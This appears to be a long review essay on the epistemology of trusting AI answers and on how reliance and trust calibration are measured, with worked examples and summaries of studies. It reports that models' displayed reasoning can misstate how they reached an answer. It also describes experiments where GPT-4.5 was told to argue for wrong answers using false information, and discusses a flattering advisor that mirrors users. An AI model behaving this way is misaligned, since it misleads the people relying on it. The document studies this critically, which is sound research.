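The classifier's accusations became much less reliable in the town because the town had a different mix of people. Such changes are a problem for anyone who relies on a system's past performance. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs closely matched the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors could have been wrong, but the system's American record couldn't show whether they were.

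A developer can also update an AI system, so that its earlier record belongs to a somewhat different system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what users should do when they disagree with a system that changes in this way. Computational reliabilism suggests following the user or the system, whichever is more reliable. *A moving target* objects that hospitals and other institutions already use AI systems for serious decisions without knowing which is more reliable.

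*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) connects this problem with epistemic safety. If a small change in the inputs would have made a correct output wrong, the user who believed it was lucky to be right. High average accuracy on the original inputs doesn't rule out such luck.

It is also unclear which track record to use for a chatbot. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines the reliability of a computational process relative to a particular task, such as detecting fractures in medical images. Radiologists can collect a thousand such images and count the system's mistakes. But when somebody asks a chatbot whether an old ankle injury could explain new hip pain, the question might count as one about anatomy, one about diagnosis, or one that worried patients typically ask. The chatbot's accuracy could differ among these types.

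The generality problem becomes a practical difficulty when a recipient relies on an AI's test score. The recipient can reduce it by looking for a test with questions similar to their own, and giving the score less weight when the questions are less similar. For an unusual question, there may be no test close enough to be much help.

Even if there is good evidence that a system is reliable, the recipient may not have it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, notes that companies keep the training data and internal parameters of their leading models private, so the public has to rely on the companies' own standards. Under Durán's definition, people can be justified in believing an output because the algorithm is reliable, even if they haven't seen the evidence. But someone choosing between two systems needs to know which is reliable. Outsiders can test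 a model without its parameters, but only the company can say whether the test questions were in its training data.

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) doubts that outside evidence can ever be enough to show that an artefact is reliable, because he thinks its reliability depends indispensably on its internal features. A well-known image classifier partly supports him. It was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on snow in the background. It would have looked reliable in any number of tests with wolves in snow and huskies on grass. Examining how it worked revealed the fault, although a test with huskies in snow would have revealed it too. Computational reliabilists can therefore use information about how a system works as one kind of evidence among others, without requiring anyone to follow every step.

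Humphreys has raised a different objection, about very rare but very serious errors. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates it with a face-recognition system that has always identified the right suspect. If the system then places one innocent person at a crime scene, its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks such a serious mistake could still be reason to stop regarding it as reliable. Durán replies that these errors occur when some of the evidence for the system's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He therefore sets out conditions under which users should suspend or revise their judgement of the system.

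One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket had a higher horizontal velocity, and the software failed when it tried to store a number too large for the space available. Engineers had good reason to stop trusting the software after this one failure because it revealed a fault that would recur on similar flights. A harmless failure in a simulator would have given them the same reason. The severity of an error matters in a different way, since users should demand more reliability before they act when an error would be more severe.

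### AI systems as epistemic authorities

People rely on calculators and clocks without usually regarding them as authorities. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts these devices with doctors, whom patients trust for their training and experience. It suggests that chatbots' humanlike language encourages people to defer to chatbots too. Humanlike language may explain why people treat chatbots as authorities, but it doesn't justify doing so.

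*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Hauswald's justification for relying on AI answers. He argues that an AI system can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, because its users relate to it much as laypeople relate to experts. The system has information they lack, they can't see how it reached its answer, and they defer to it. A patient can't follow a specialist's reasoning either, so opacity alone doesn't distinguish AI systems from human experts.

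In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) agrees that some AI systems are demonstrably reliable enough to be authorities, but recommends that users treat an AI output as one reason to weigh with their others. He rejects AI preemptionism, the view that these systems' outputs should replace the user's own reasons. He argues that the usual objections to pre-emption apply with more force to AI systems because they are opaque, their authority reinforces itself, and they don't show signs of failure as people do. For example, a doctor facing a case beyond their expertise may hesitate or refer the patient to a colleague.

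One advantage he claims for this policy is that it keeps users engaged, so they don't lose their expertise. That gives a radiologist a good reason to keep forming her own opinions, but it doesn't show that giving her opinion some weight will make today's diagnosis more accurate. That depends on whether she notices things the system misses, as with the traveller's cart tracks.

The authority of human experts depends partly on institutions, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. Marchal and colleagues argue that AI agents need similar institutional support, and that a trustworthy agent should itself have three properties. They define these properties by how the agent behaves and leave open whether it has beliefs.

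An agent must first be competent. Marchal and colleagues want developers to meet agreed standards in each field before they release a system widely, with experts supervising the tests. Competence includes telling established facts from speculation and keeping up with changes. An agent that learns there is a new pope, for example, should also revise what it reports about the views of the Catholic Church.

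An agent's claims must also be falsifiable. The agent should be able to supply a record of the evidence and tools it used, and say what would show its conclusion to be wrong. Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning current models display can be a plausible story about an answer the models reached some other way. Finally, an agent should behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, for instance by telling the truth and admitting the limits of its knowledge.

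A patient who couldn't judge the original diagnosis probably couldn't judge a record of the evidence for it either. The record is still useful to the patient if independent doctors examine a sample of such records and publish what they find. Marchal and colleagues also propose secure digital credentials that identify an agent's developer and model version. After an overnight update, recipients could then tell whether a published test was of the version they were using.

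The proposal is weakest for agents that know more than any human expert. Marchal and colleagues suggest that evaluators would then have to judge an agent's reasoning by qualities such as plausibility, testability and consistency. Testability would help, because people can check whether a prediction comes true even if nobody understands the theory behind it. But a consistent and plausible argument can have a false conclusion, and people may find correct ideas implausible when those ideas are far beyond what they know.

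### What a correct answer leaves out

Even if the evidence is good and the AI system's answer is correct, the recipient may not understand why it is correct, and this has practical disadvantages. For example, a traveller who knows only to turn left, and has not seen a map, cannot work out another route if the bridge is down.

Durán's main example of a useful algorithm, BenevolentAI, illustrates the same point. This system searches biomedical data, and it helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. It also produced a graph of the biology behind the suggestion. Baricitinib acts on one protein that helps the virus get into cells, and on others involved in inflammation. With the graph, researchers could see why several other drugs that act on the first protein looked less promising. If they had received only the name "baricitinib", the answer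 would have been just as correct, but they would have learned nothing from it about the other drugs.

Understanding why an answer is correct can also help people notice when it no longer is. A taxpayer who knows that a deduction is allowed because she works from home will think to ask again when she moves to an office. If she knows only that the deduction is allowed, she may keep claiming it after the move.

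Inkeri Koskinen argues that opaque AI undermines the trust scientists need to have in one another, because an AI system can't be a proper object of trust and the scientists who use it can't properly answer for results they are unable to examine. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that scientists don't need full transparency for trust. His view fits how people treat other opaque tools. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing how it works can still answer for having read the trials and considered the patient's allergies. Likewise, a person who acts on an AI answer can be responsible for choosing the source and deciding to act, even if they can't defend the answer itself.

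Hila is concerned about what happens when many people accept answers they don't understand. Hila distinguishes reliable belief from reflective knowledge, which requires access to good reasons for the belief. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge grows and improves because people examine the reasons for what they believe.
2. Reliable AI answers give people less incentive to learn those reasons.
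3. So fewer people will be able to examine them, or to notice the AI systems' mistakes.
4. AI systems learn from what people have worked out, so they will eventually have poorer material to learn from.

Making the systems more reliable would not solve this problem, because their reliability tempts people to stop learning. Hila allows that the process might correct itself, because people would have a new incentive to reason for themselves if the supply of reliable knowledge stopped growing. The argument is a prediction and doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

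One reply is that people have always depended on experts. Hardwig thought that people who tried to do without them would end up with worse beliefs, and commuters cross bridges without checking the engineers' calculations. Hila agrees that people must take most of their beliefs from others, but thinks they also have a duty to apply the highest standards in their own field and to keep assessing the sources they use in other fields. Commuters can leave the calculations to engineers because the engineers understand them.

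So the reply works for only some recipients. A driver who never understood engines loses no understanding by asking an AI system instead of a mechanic. But if mechanics also stop learning how engines work, there may be nobody left who can tell when the system is wrong.

Nobody had justified the answers to the nine conjectures before an AI model recently settled them, so one part of Hila's argument is out of date, the claim that language models only pass on knowledge people have already justified. This makes the loss of understanding a more immediate concern, because a proof checker can establish that such a result is correct before anyone understands why.

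### The STOC 2027 rules

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to decide how to handle such results. In August 2026, Feige reported in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that works done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at the field's major conferences, were becoming more frequent. The programme committee of one of those conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), adopted new rules for 2027 and gave its reasons in *Explaining the New Policies*.

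The committee starts from the premise that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems. It expects that such authors often couldn't explain their result well, or say why they studied the question and what to try next. Conferences are meant to help researchers learn from one another, so a speaker who can't answer basic questions is of little use there, even if the theorem is true.

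Each submission must therefore come with a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so even a correct and important proof could be rejected.

Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose any substantial use, but the call for papers requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the submission. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly because the committee thinks authors should be willing to stand behind their work.

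The committee wanted to limit the number of papers as well as to address understanding, so it allowed each author no more than five. The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions, and the committee guessed that this one might receive between 1,200 and 1,600. The public list has 1,665. Requiring a video also discourages low-effort submissions, so the rule would have some use even if nobody cared about understanding. The committee describes all the changes as experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027.

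Some computer scientists think a paper's origin shouldn't matter. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a 2026 mailing-list discussion, one contributor points out that language models help authors produce machine-checked proofs in a reasonable time. Readers might therefore have more reason to trust these papers than ones people wrote unaided. This is a good argument about whether the theorems are true, and nothing in STOC's rules contradicts it. STOC requires the video for people who want to learn from the authors as well as use their theorem.

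### Moral advice

Understanding may matter most when the advice is about right and wrong. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, a talk on work in progress, mentions a person who had a huge fight with their spouse and asks a language model whether to apologise. Suppose the model correctly answers "yes", and the person apologises only because of that answer. Apologising is the right act, but the apology lacks much of its value, because the spouse presumably wanted them to see what they had done wrong, and they still don't.

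Many philosophers object to moral deference because they think a good person should grasp why an act is right and do it for that reason. A second objection is that it is hard to establish a track record for moral advice. A traveller eventually finds out whether the road led to the town, but people who disagree about whether an apology was due may still disagree after seeing everything that followed.

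Löschke argues that an adviser on any subject needs to be more than reliable, because advice is supposed to give people reasons. He contrasts advice with an old rope that a climber has to use to get off a mountain before dark. The climber relies on the rope but already had a reason to come down. The contrast is less clear for factual advice. A thermometer that shows −10 degrees gives its owner a reason to wear a coat just by being reliable evidence that it is cold outside.

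Moral advice can sometimes work in the same way. People judge their own quarrels badly, and someone who knows this might reasonably take a fair-minded friend's word that they were in the wrong before they can see it themselves. Löschke thinks we expect such a friend to care about us and to consider our life as a whole. If an AI system can't care about anyone, it can't be that kind of adviser. It might still point out that the spouse had asked for help three times that evening, and the person could then work out for themselves why they should apologise.

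## How trust calibration is defined and measured

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how far operators should trust machines too complex to understand fully, and set out terms that much later work has adopted. They define trust as an attitude in which someone expects a person or machine to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust calibration is the match between this trust and what the machine can do, an idea that *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces to a 1987 paper by Muir. People who trust a machine too much may misuse it by relying on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little may reject good help, which Lee and See call disuse.

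Trust calibration is different from a source's own calibration. A traveller may trust a guide far too little even if the guide's stated confidence matches how often the guide is right.

Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one guide is right 90% of the time and another 60%, but a traveller expects them to be right 76% and 74% of the time. The traveller's average estimate of 75% is correct, but the two estimates barely differ. If reaching the town is worth 100 and spending the night at the inn instead is worth 70, the traveller will follow either guide, but should follow only the better one.

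Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the source or a particular time. A traveller who expects the better guide to be right 90% of the time everywhere has the right overall figure but low functional specificity. This traveller will follow the guide onto forest tracks, where the guide is right only 60% of the time and staying at the inn would be better. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the source. A chatbot user's trust has low temporal specificity if it stays the same for months while some updates improve the system and others make it worse.

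### Asking people how much they trust a source

Researchers still use Lee and See's definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and describes appropriate trust as a match between how well users think a system performs and how well it actually performs. The definition is hard to apply because most questionnaires don't measure trust in the same units as reliability.

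In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had an AI system help people spot fake hotel reviews. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the system's answers without explanations gave an average rating of 4.45. The system classified 86% of reviews correctly in general, but only half of the 16 that each participant saw, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A rating of 4.45 can't be compared with either accuracy figure to determine whether participants trusted the system too much. Asking them how many of the next 20 answers they expected to be right would be more informative.

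People's self-reports also only partly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis add that people may give high ratings to a system that simply agrees with them.

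*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) criticises the common assumption in calibration research that people who trust a source more will check it less. In a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, the correlation between generally trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting was only 0.01. Pyae measured each with a single question, and people may overstate how much they check, so the survey could have missed a weak link. The result also gives little reason to abandon calibration as a goal, since a traveller who knows exactly how reliable a guide is may still want a second opinion if one is easy to get and a mistake would be serious.

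Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. They find that nearly all studies measure reliance but few measure doubt or checking directly. If two people follow the same correct answer, they get the same reliance score, even if one of them checked it and the other never thought to. This suggests that researchers should measure checking separately from trust. A patient who can't check a diagnosis may also doubt it and follow it anyway because they have no better option.

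### Counting how often people switch

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered a question, saw the source's answer and then gave a final answer. The simplest measure of reliance in such an experiment is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as

switch fraction = switches to the source's answer / initial disagreements.

This leaves out cases where the participant and the source agreed from the start, since the participant didn't have to choose between two answers. Some studies also report the agreement fraction, the proportion of all final answers that match the source's. This fraction can be high just because the questions were easy and everyone got them right.

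When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

Suppose a traveller thinks the town is 10 kilometres away, hears a guide say 20, and settles on 14. The weight of advice is the 4-kilometre change divided by the 10-kilometre gap between the first estimate and the advice, or 0.4. It would be 0 if the traveller ignored the guide and 1 if the traveller adopted the guide's figure. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It doesn't show the direction of the change, so a traveller who lowered the estimate to 6 kilometres would also score 0.4.

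Neither measure shows whether someone relied on the source too much or too little, because that depends on how good the source and the recipient are. Suppose the traveller's errors have a standard deviation of 4 kilometres and the guide's have one of 2, and that the errors are independent and average zero. To minimise the expected squared error, the traveller should give the guide's estimate a weight of

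4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8.

A weight of 0.4 is then too low. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the best weight would be 0.2, and 0.4 would be too high.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of measures that take account of who was right. The first applies when the recipient's first answer was wrong and the source was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to the source's right answer / cases where the recipient was wrong and the source was right.

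The second applies when the recipient was right at first and the source was wrong:

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the recipient kept / cases where the recipient was right and the source was wrong.

A perfect recipient would score 1 on both measures. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used the first measure and nine used the second. Both leave out cases where the source confirmed the recipient's mistake. Schemmer and colleagues think it makes a major ethical difference whether an AI system led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

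Some researchers count it as over-reliance when a person follows wrong advice that matches what they already believed, and others do not. If a traveller and a guide both wrongly think the town is to the right, and the traveller goes right, the older way of scoring treats this as over-reliance. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

The paired measures also work badly for people who have no answer of their own. A patient with no idea what is causing a rash has no correct first answer to keep, so relative self-reliance can't be measured. An experimenter could make the patient guess, but the experiment would then measure how people treat their guesses. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people outside the laboratory often see advice before forming a view, and that giving a first answer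 may make people reluctant to change it.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a recipient and a source disagree on 100 two-option questions. The source is right on 80 of them, so the recipient is right on the other 20. Nothing the recipient can see distinguishes the 80 from the 20. These are the expected results of different policies:

| Policy | Switches to right advice (out of 80) | Keeps a right answer (out of 20) | Correct final answers |
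|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Switch at random 80% of the time | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Switch at random half the time | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Never switch | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Always switching is the best policy available to this recipient, but it scores 0 out of 20 on resisting bad advice, which looks like extreme over-reliance. Someone who switches at random 80% of the time scores 4 out of 20 and so may seem more discerning, but gets 12 fewer answers right because they also reject 16 pieces of good advice.

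Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula. If the source is right with probability r, and the recipient follows it with probability s whether it is right or wrong, the expected proportion of correct answers is

rs + (1 − r)(1 − s).

When r is above one half, this increases with s, so the recipient should always follow the source. In the example, the recipient should expect the source to be right 80% of the time but follow it every time, so calibrated trust doesn't mean following a source only as often as it is right.

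Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using "over-reliance" for following more of a system's recommendations than are correct. That definition suits people who can tell which recommendations are correct, since they can get everything right only by following exactly those. People who can't tell do best to follow all of a reliable system's recommendations, but the definition counts this as over-reliance whenever some of them are wrong.

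The example also shows how to tell whether someone can distinguish right advice from wrong. A person who switches at random with probability s has a relative AI reliance of s and a relative self-reliance of 1 − s, which always add up to 1. Discrimination can therefore be measured as

relative AI reliance + relative self-reliance − 1,

which is how much more often the person switches to right advice than to wrong advice.

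In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure to show that these participants were good at recognising wrong advice. But the participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, only about 1.5 percentage points less often than to right advice. Their relative self-reliance was high because they resisted most advice, whether it was right or wrong.

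Schemmer and colleagues also describe the first figure as severe under-reliance. But participants were right about 55.5% of the reviews before seeing the advice and 53.9% afterwards, so they would have done slightly better on these 16 reviews by ignoring it. On reviews where the system was right 86% of the time, the same behaviour would have been a serious mistake.

Scores can also improve without people getting better at discriminating between right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes this about its own experiment. One change to the advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, but its effect on how often people followed the advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice.

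Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if a source's errors follow no detectable pattern, people should always follow either their own judgment or the source's, whichever is better on average. They designed their measures for sources that make some detectable errors.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to outcome-graded reliance, which counts following advice as appropriate only if the advice turns out to be right. Suppose two loan applications are identical and an AI system predicts that neither applicant will default, but one of them does. Under outcome grading, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should follow the source when they can expect it to do better than they would. This expectation can depend on the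 type of case. Experienced photographers, for instance, usually leave a camera's automatic exposure on but override it in snow.

A person can get a perfect outcome-graded score and still make bad decisions. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that is right about only 10% of pictures but gives explanations that let users see when it is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, and Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, both follow the system only when it is right. They rely on it equally well, but with its help Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

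### Measuring what poor reliance costs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with an apparent contradiction. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the advice more. Yet most of their lost accuracy may come from following wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less.

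A recipient can follow wrong advice more often than they reject right advice and still do better by always following the advice. Suppose the recipient and the adviser disagree in 100 cases, with the adviser right in 80 and the recipient right in 20. A recipient who switches to the adviser's answer at random 90% of the time gets 74 right on average. Of the 26 mistakes, 18 come from following wrong advice and eight from rejecting right advice. Switching every time would get 80 right.

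Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by comparing average payoffs. Their measure uses four quantities:

- B is the payoff the recipient actually gets.
- R₀ is the payoff from always following the source or always following oneself, whichever is higher.
- R is the highest payoff for someone who makes perfect use of the information available in each case.
- Rₘ is the highest payoff for someone who follows the source as often as the recipient does, but in the best-chosen cases.

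They then divide the recipient's loss into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀).

Reliance loss comes from following the source too often or too rarely, which can happen when a person misjudges its reliability. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose 80 of the 100 disagreements are about main roads, where a guide is right 72 times, and 20 are about forest tracks, where the guide is right eight times. The traveller can see which kind of road it is. The best policy is to switch on main roads and not on forest tracks, which gives 72 + 12 = 84 correct answers. In numbers of correct answers, the losses are:

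| Policy | Correct | Best possible at that switching rate | Lost through switching rate | Lost through choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on main roads only | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch | 80 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Switch at random 80% of the time | 68 | 84 | 0 | 16 |
| Switch at random half the time | 50 | 60 | 24 | 10 |

Guo and colleagues would divide these losses by R − R₀, which is 84 − 80 = 4. The traveller who always switches relies on the guide too much but loses only four answers as a result, while the traveller who switches at random 80% of the time loses 16 despite having the right switching rate.

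Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants followed the AI system somewhat too often, but most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

### Which measure suits advice that people can't check

If the traveller can't tell the two kinds of road apart, the best policy is to switch every time, which gives 80 correct answers. R and R₀ are then equal, so Guo and colleagues' formulas divide by zero, but the payoffs can still be compared. Someone who switches at random 80% of the time gets 12 fewer right, all because they switch too seldom. When the traveller could tell the roads apart, the same behaviour was a failure of discrimination, so a fair score depends on what the recipient could have known.

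This can be hard to establish. In experiments with texts such as hotel reviews, nearly every case is unique. Guo and colleagues' upper estimate of R treats the details of each case as if they revealed the right answer. In the 100 disagreements, this would raise R to 100 and count 20 mistakes against the person who always switches, though nobody in that position could have avoided them. This is the same problem as with grading by outcomes. Their lower estimate groups similar cases coarsely enough for its results to hold up on new data. They mainly used the upper estimate and report that the lower one confirmed their conclusions. The lower estimate is more suitable for advice that recipients can't check, provided that they could recognise the groups.

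Even the lower estimate is based on a perfect reasoner who knows how often the source is right in each group. A newly arrived traveller doesn't know this, and may lose a lot while reasoning sensibly from the little they do know. The loss shows what better information could have been worth to the traveller, and isn't necessarily a reason to criticise their decision.

Given these limits, comparing payoffs is the better way to judge how people use unverifiable advice. It doesn't penalise them for following a source that is usually right, and it can give more weight to worse mistakes. Guo and colleagues' version covers only the choice between the source's answer and one's own, so it would need a third option for a traveller who could also stay at the inn.

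Outcome-based measures can still test whether recipients really can't judge the advice. If people switch to right answers much more often than to wrong ones, they have some ability to tell the two apart, which a policy of always following the source may waste. The experimenter has to know the right answers to run this test, so the result may not apply to questions that nobody can yet answer.

These measures also show harm that an average can hide. Doctors who follow a diagnostic system whenever they disagree with it may be making the best possible use of it, but their hospital would still want to know how many correct diagnoses they gave up and what happened to those patients.

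## Experiments on reliance with and without feedback

Psychologists have long studied advice with judge-advisor experiments, in which a participant, the judge, answers each question before and after hearing an advisor's answer. In some experiments, researchers give the judge feedback by revealing the correct answer before the next question. Over a series of questions, researchers can see whether judges learn to rely on the better advisors.

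With feedback, people usually rely more on advisors with better records. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite several experiments that found this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People can sometimes learn a little about an advisor without feedback too. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), as Jones and colleagues describe it, judges guessed the years of historical events, and advisors gave their own guesses, each with a range around it. Yaniv and Kleinberger thought that judges could spot a poor advisor by a very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, or by an absurd guess, such as 1450 for the US Constitution. A guess of 1778 might instead remind the judge of the right date.

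These clues help only people who already know something about the subject. A judge who had never heard of the United States would see nothing wrong with 1450.

### When agreement stands in for feedback

People who get no feedback can still notice whether an advisor agrees with them. According to Jones and colleagues, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people put more trust in advisors who confidently agreed with them. Agreement can be a sensible way to judge an advisor, because two people who are usually right will usually agree.

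Suppose a traveller never finds out which road was correct, but forms an opinion at each fork before asking a guide. Let c be how often the traveller is right and r how often the guide is right, and assume that their mistakes are independent. At a fork with two roads, they agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = cr + (1 − c)(1 − r).

| Traveller's own accuracy | Agreement with the 90% guide | Agreement with the 60% guide |
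|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |

A traveller who is right 70% of the time will agree more often with the better guide, and could eventually identify it that way. But this would take about nine times as many forks as it would with feedback, because the rates of agreement (66% and 54%) are much closer together than the guides' rates of accuracy (90% and 60%). A traveller who is right half the time learns nothing from agreement. One who is usually wrong, perhaps because of a bad map, will come to prefer the weaker guide.

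Agreement also misleads when the advisor's opinion depends on the recipient's. A flatterer who repeats whatever the traveller thinks will agree at every fork. If the traveller is right 70% of the time, so is the flatterer. But the flatterer will look far better than a guide who is right 90% of the time and agrees with the traveller at only 66% of forks.

### Chatbots with good and bad records

Early researchers on computer advisors mostly studied whether people trust them more or less than they trust other people. Jones and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for "algorithm aversion", trusting a computer less than is reasonable, and Logg and colleagues (2019) for "algorithm appreciation", trusting it too much. Later experiments found that people rely more on systems with higher stated or observed accuracy. The advice in these experiments usually had a fixed form, such as a yes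 or no, whereas a chatbot can argue for its answer.

Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn how reliable such a chatbot was. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. Another asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. Students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

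In the first experiment, 123 students answered all 30 questions and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The instructions didn't say that it was an AI system, but they did warn that it might not always be correct. The researchers assigned the model an answer to each question and told it to argue for that answer as effectively as possible, using false information if necessary.

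The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others and never with the rest. After each conversation, the students answered again and then saw the correct answer. The fifth conversation, the test, was about a question the student had been very unsure of, and the advisor always argued against the student's original answer. Whatever its record, the advisor was right about this question for roughly half the students.

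In the test, 95% of students switched to the advisor's answer if the advisor had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The gap between 95% and 61% is unlikely to be due to chance, so the students had learned something from the feedback. But 61% is high for an advisor that had been wrong all four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure of their original answers.

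If a recipient initially considers every level of reliability equally likely, the chance that the next answer is right is five in six after four right answers and one in six after four wrong ones. On a question with two options, the recipient would then have good reason to choose the opposite of what the always-wrong advisor recommends. A recipient who already had good experience of similar advisors, equivalent to nine right answers and one wrong one, would still think the next answer 64% likely to be right after four wrong ones. Some of the students may have reasoned this way. But afterwards they rated the always-wrong advisor at 2.5 out of 7 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, compared with 4.1 for the always-right advisor.

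Students were right 51% of the time before the test conversations and 47% after, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. Their accuracy didn't improve because the advisor was, by design, right only about half the time. The extra confidence was a mistake, though an understandable one for students with the always-right advisor.

### The same advisors without feedback

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 other students who never saw the correct answers. The advisor's record now made no difference. In the test, 90% of students switched if the advisor had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

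These students couldn't use the advisor's agreement with them in place of feedback. Each had originally answered two of the first four questions wrong, and the advisor agreed with them on two of the four, however accurate it was. They were like the traveller who is right half the time. The experiment is a good model of advice that people can't check, because they usually know too little to learn much from agreement. It doesn't show that people without feedback can never judge an AI advisor, since someone who asks a chatbot about their own field would often notice its mistakes.

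The quality of the arguments gave the students some information. When students disagreed with the advisor in the first four conversations, the always-right advisor persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53% of the time. Yet students who had rejected bad arguments were just as ready to believe the same advisor on the last question, even though they later reported that the always-wrong advisor had said incorrect things more often than the always-right one.

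The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, because the groups in the earlier experiments might have differed in some other way. It also used a harder test. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the advisor had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

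Feedback protected people from an advisor that was always wrong, but it made them easier to mislead when the advisor was right four times and then wrong. When the advisor had been right until the test, 67% of students with feedback made the mistake, compared with 38% of those without.

The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer in the last conversation of each experiment, including a fourth with human advisors. It leaves out students in the third experiment whose advisor gave an answer without discussing it.

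| Experiment | Advisor always right before | Advisor right half the time before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, students unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, students unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, students sure and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, students sure and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: feedback, AI advisor | 90% | 55% | not tested |
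| 4: feedback, human advisor | 51% | 45% | not tested |

### AI and human advisors compared

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults from the United States discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisors also had to argue for an assigned answer, often one they had rejected themselves. Everyone who received advice got feedback. Nobody told them whether the advisor was human, but 94% of those who talked to the AI system recognised it as one.

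Across all conversations, people settled on the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. A good record also increased reliance on the AI advisor more than on the human advisor. In the last conversation, people switched to the AI advisor's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the difference was only six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

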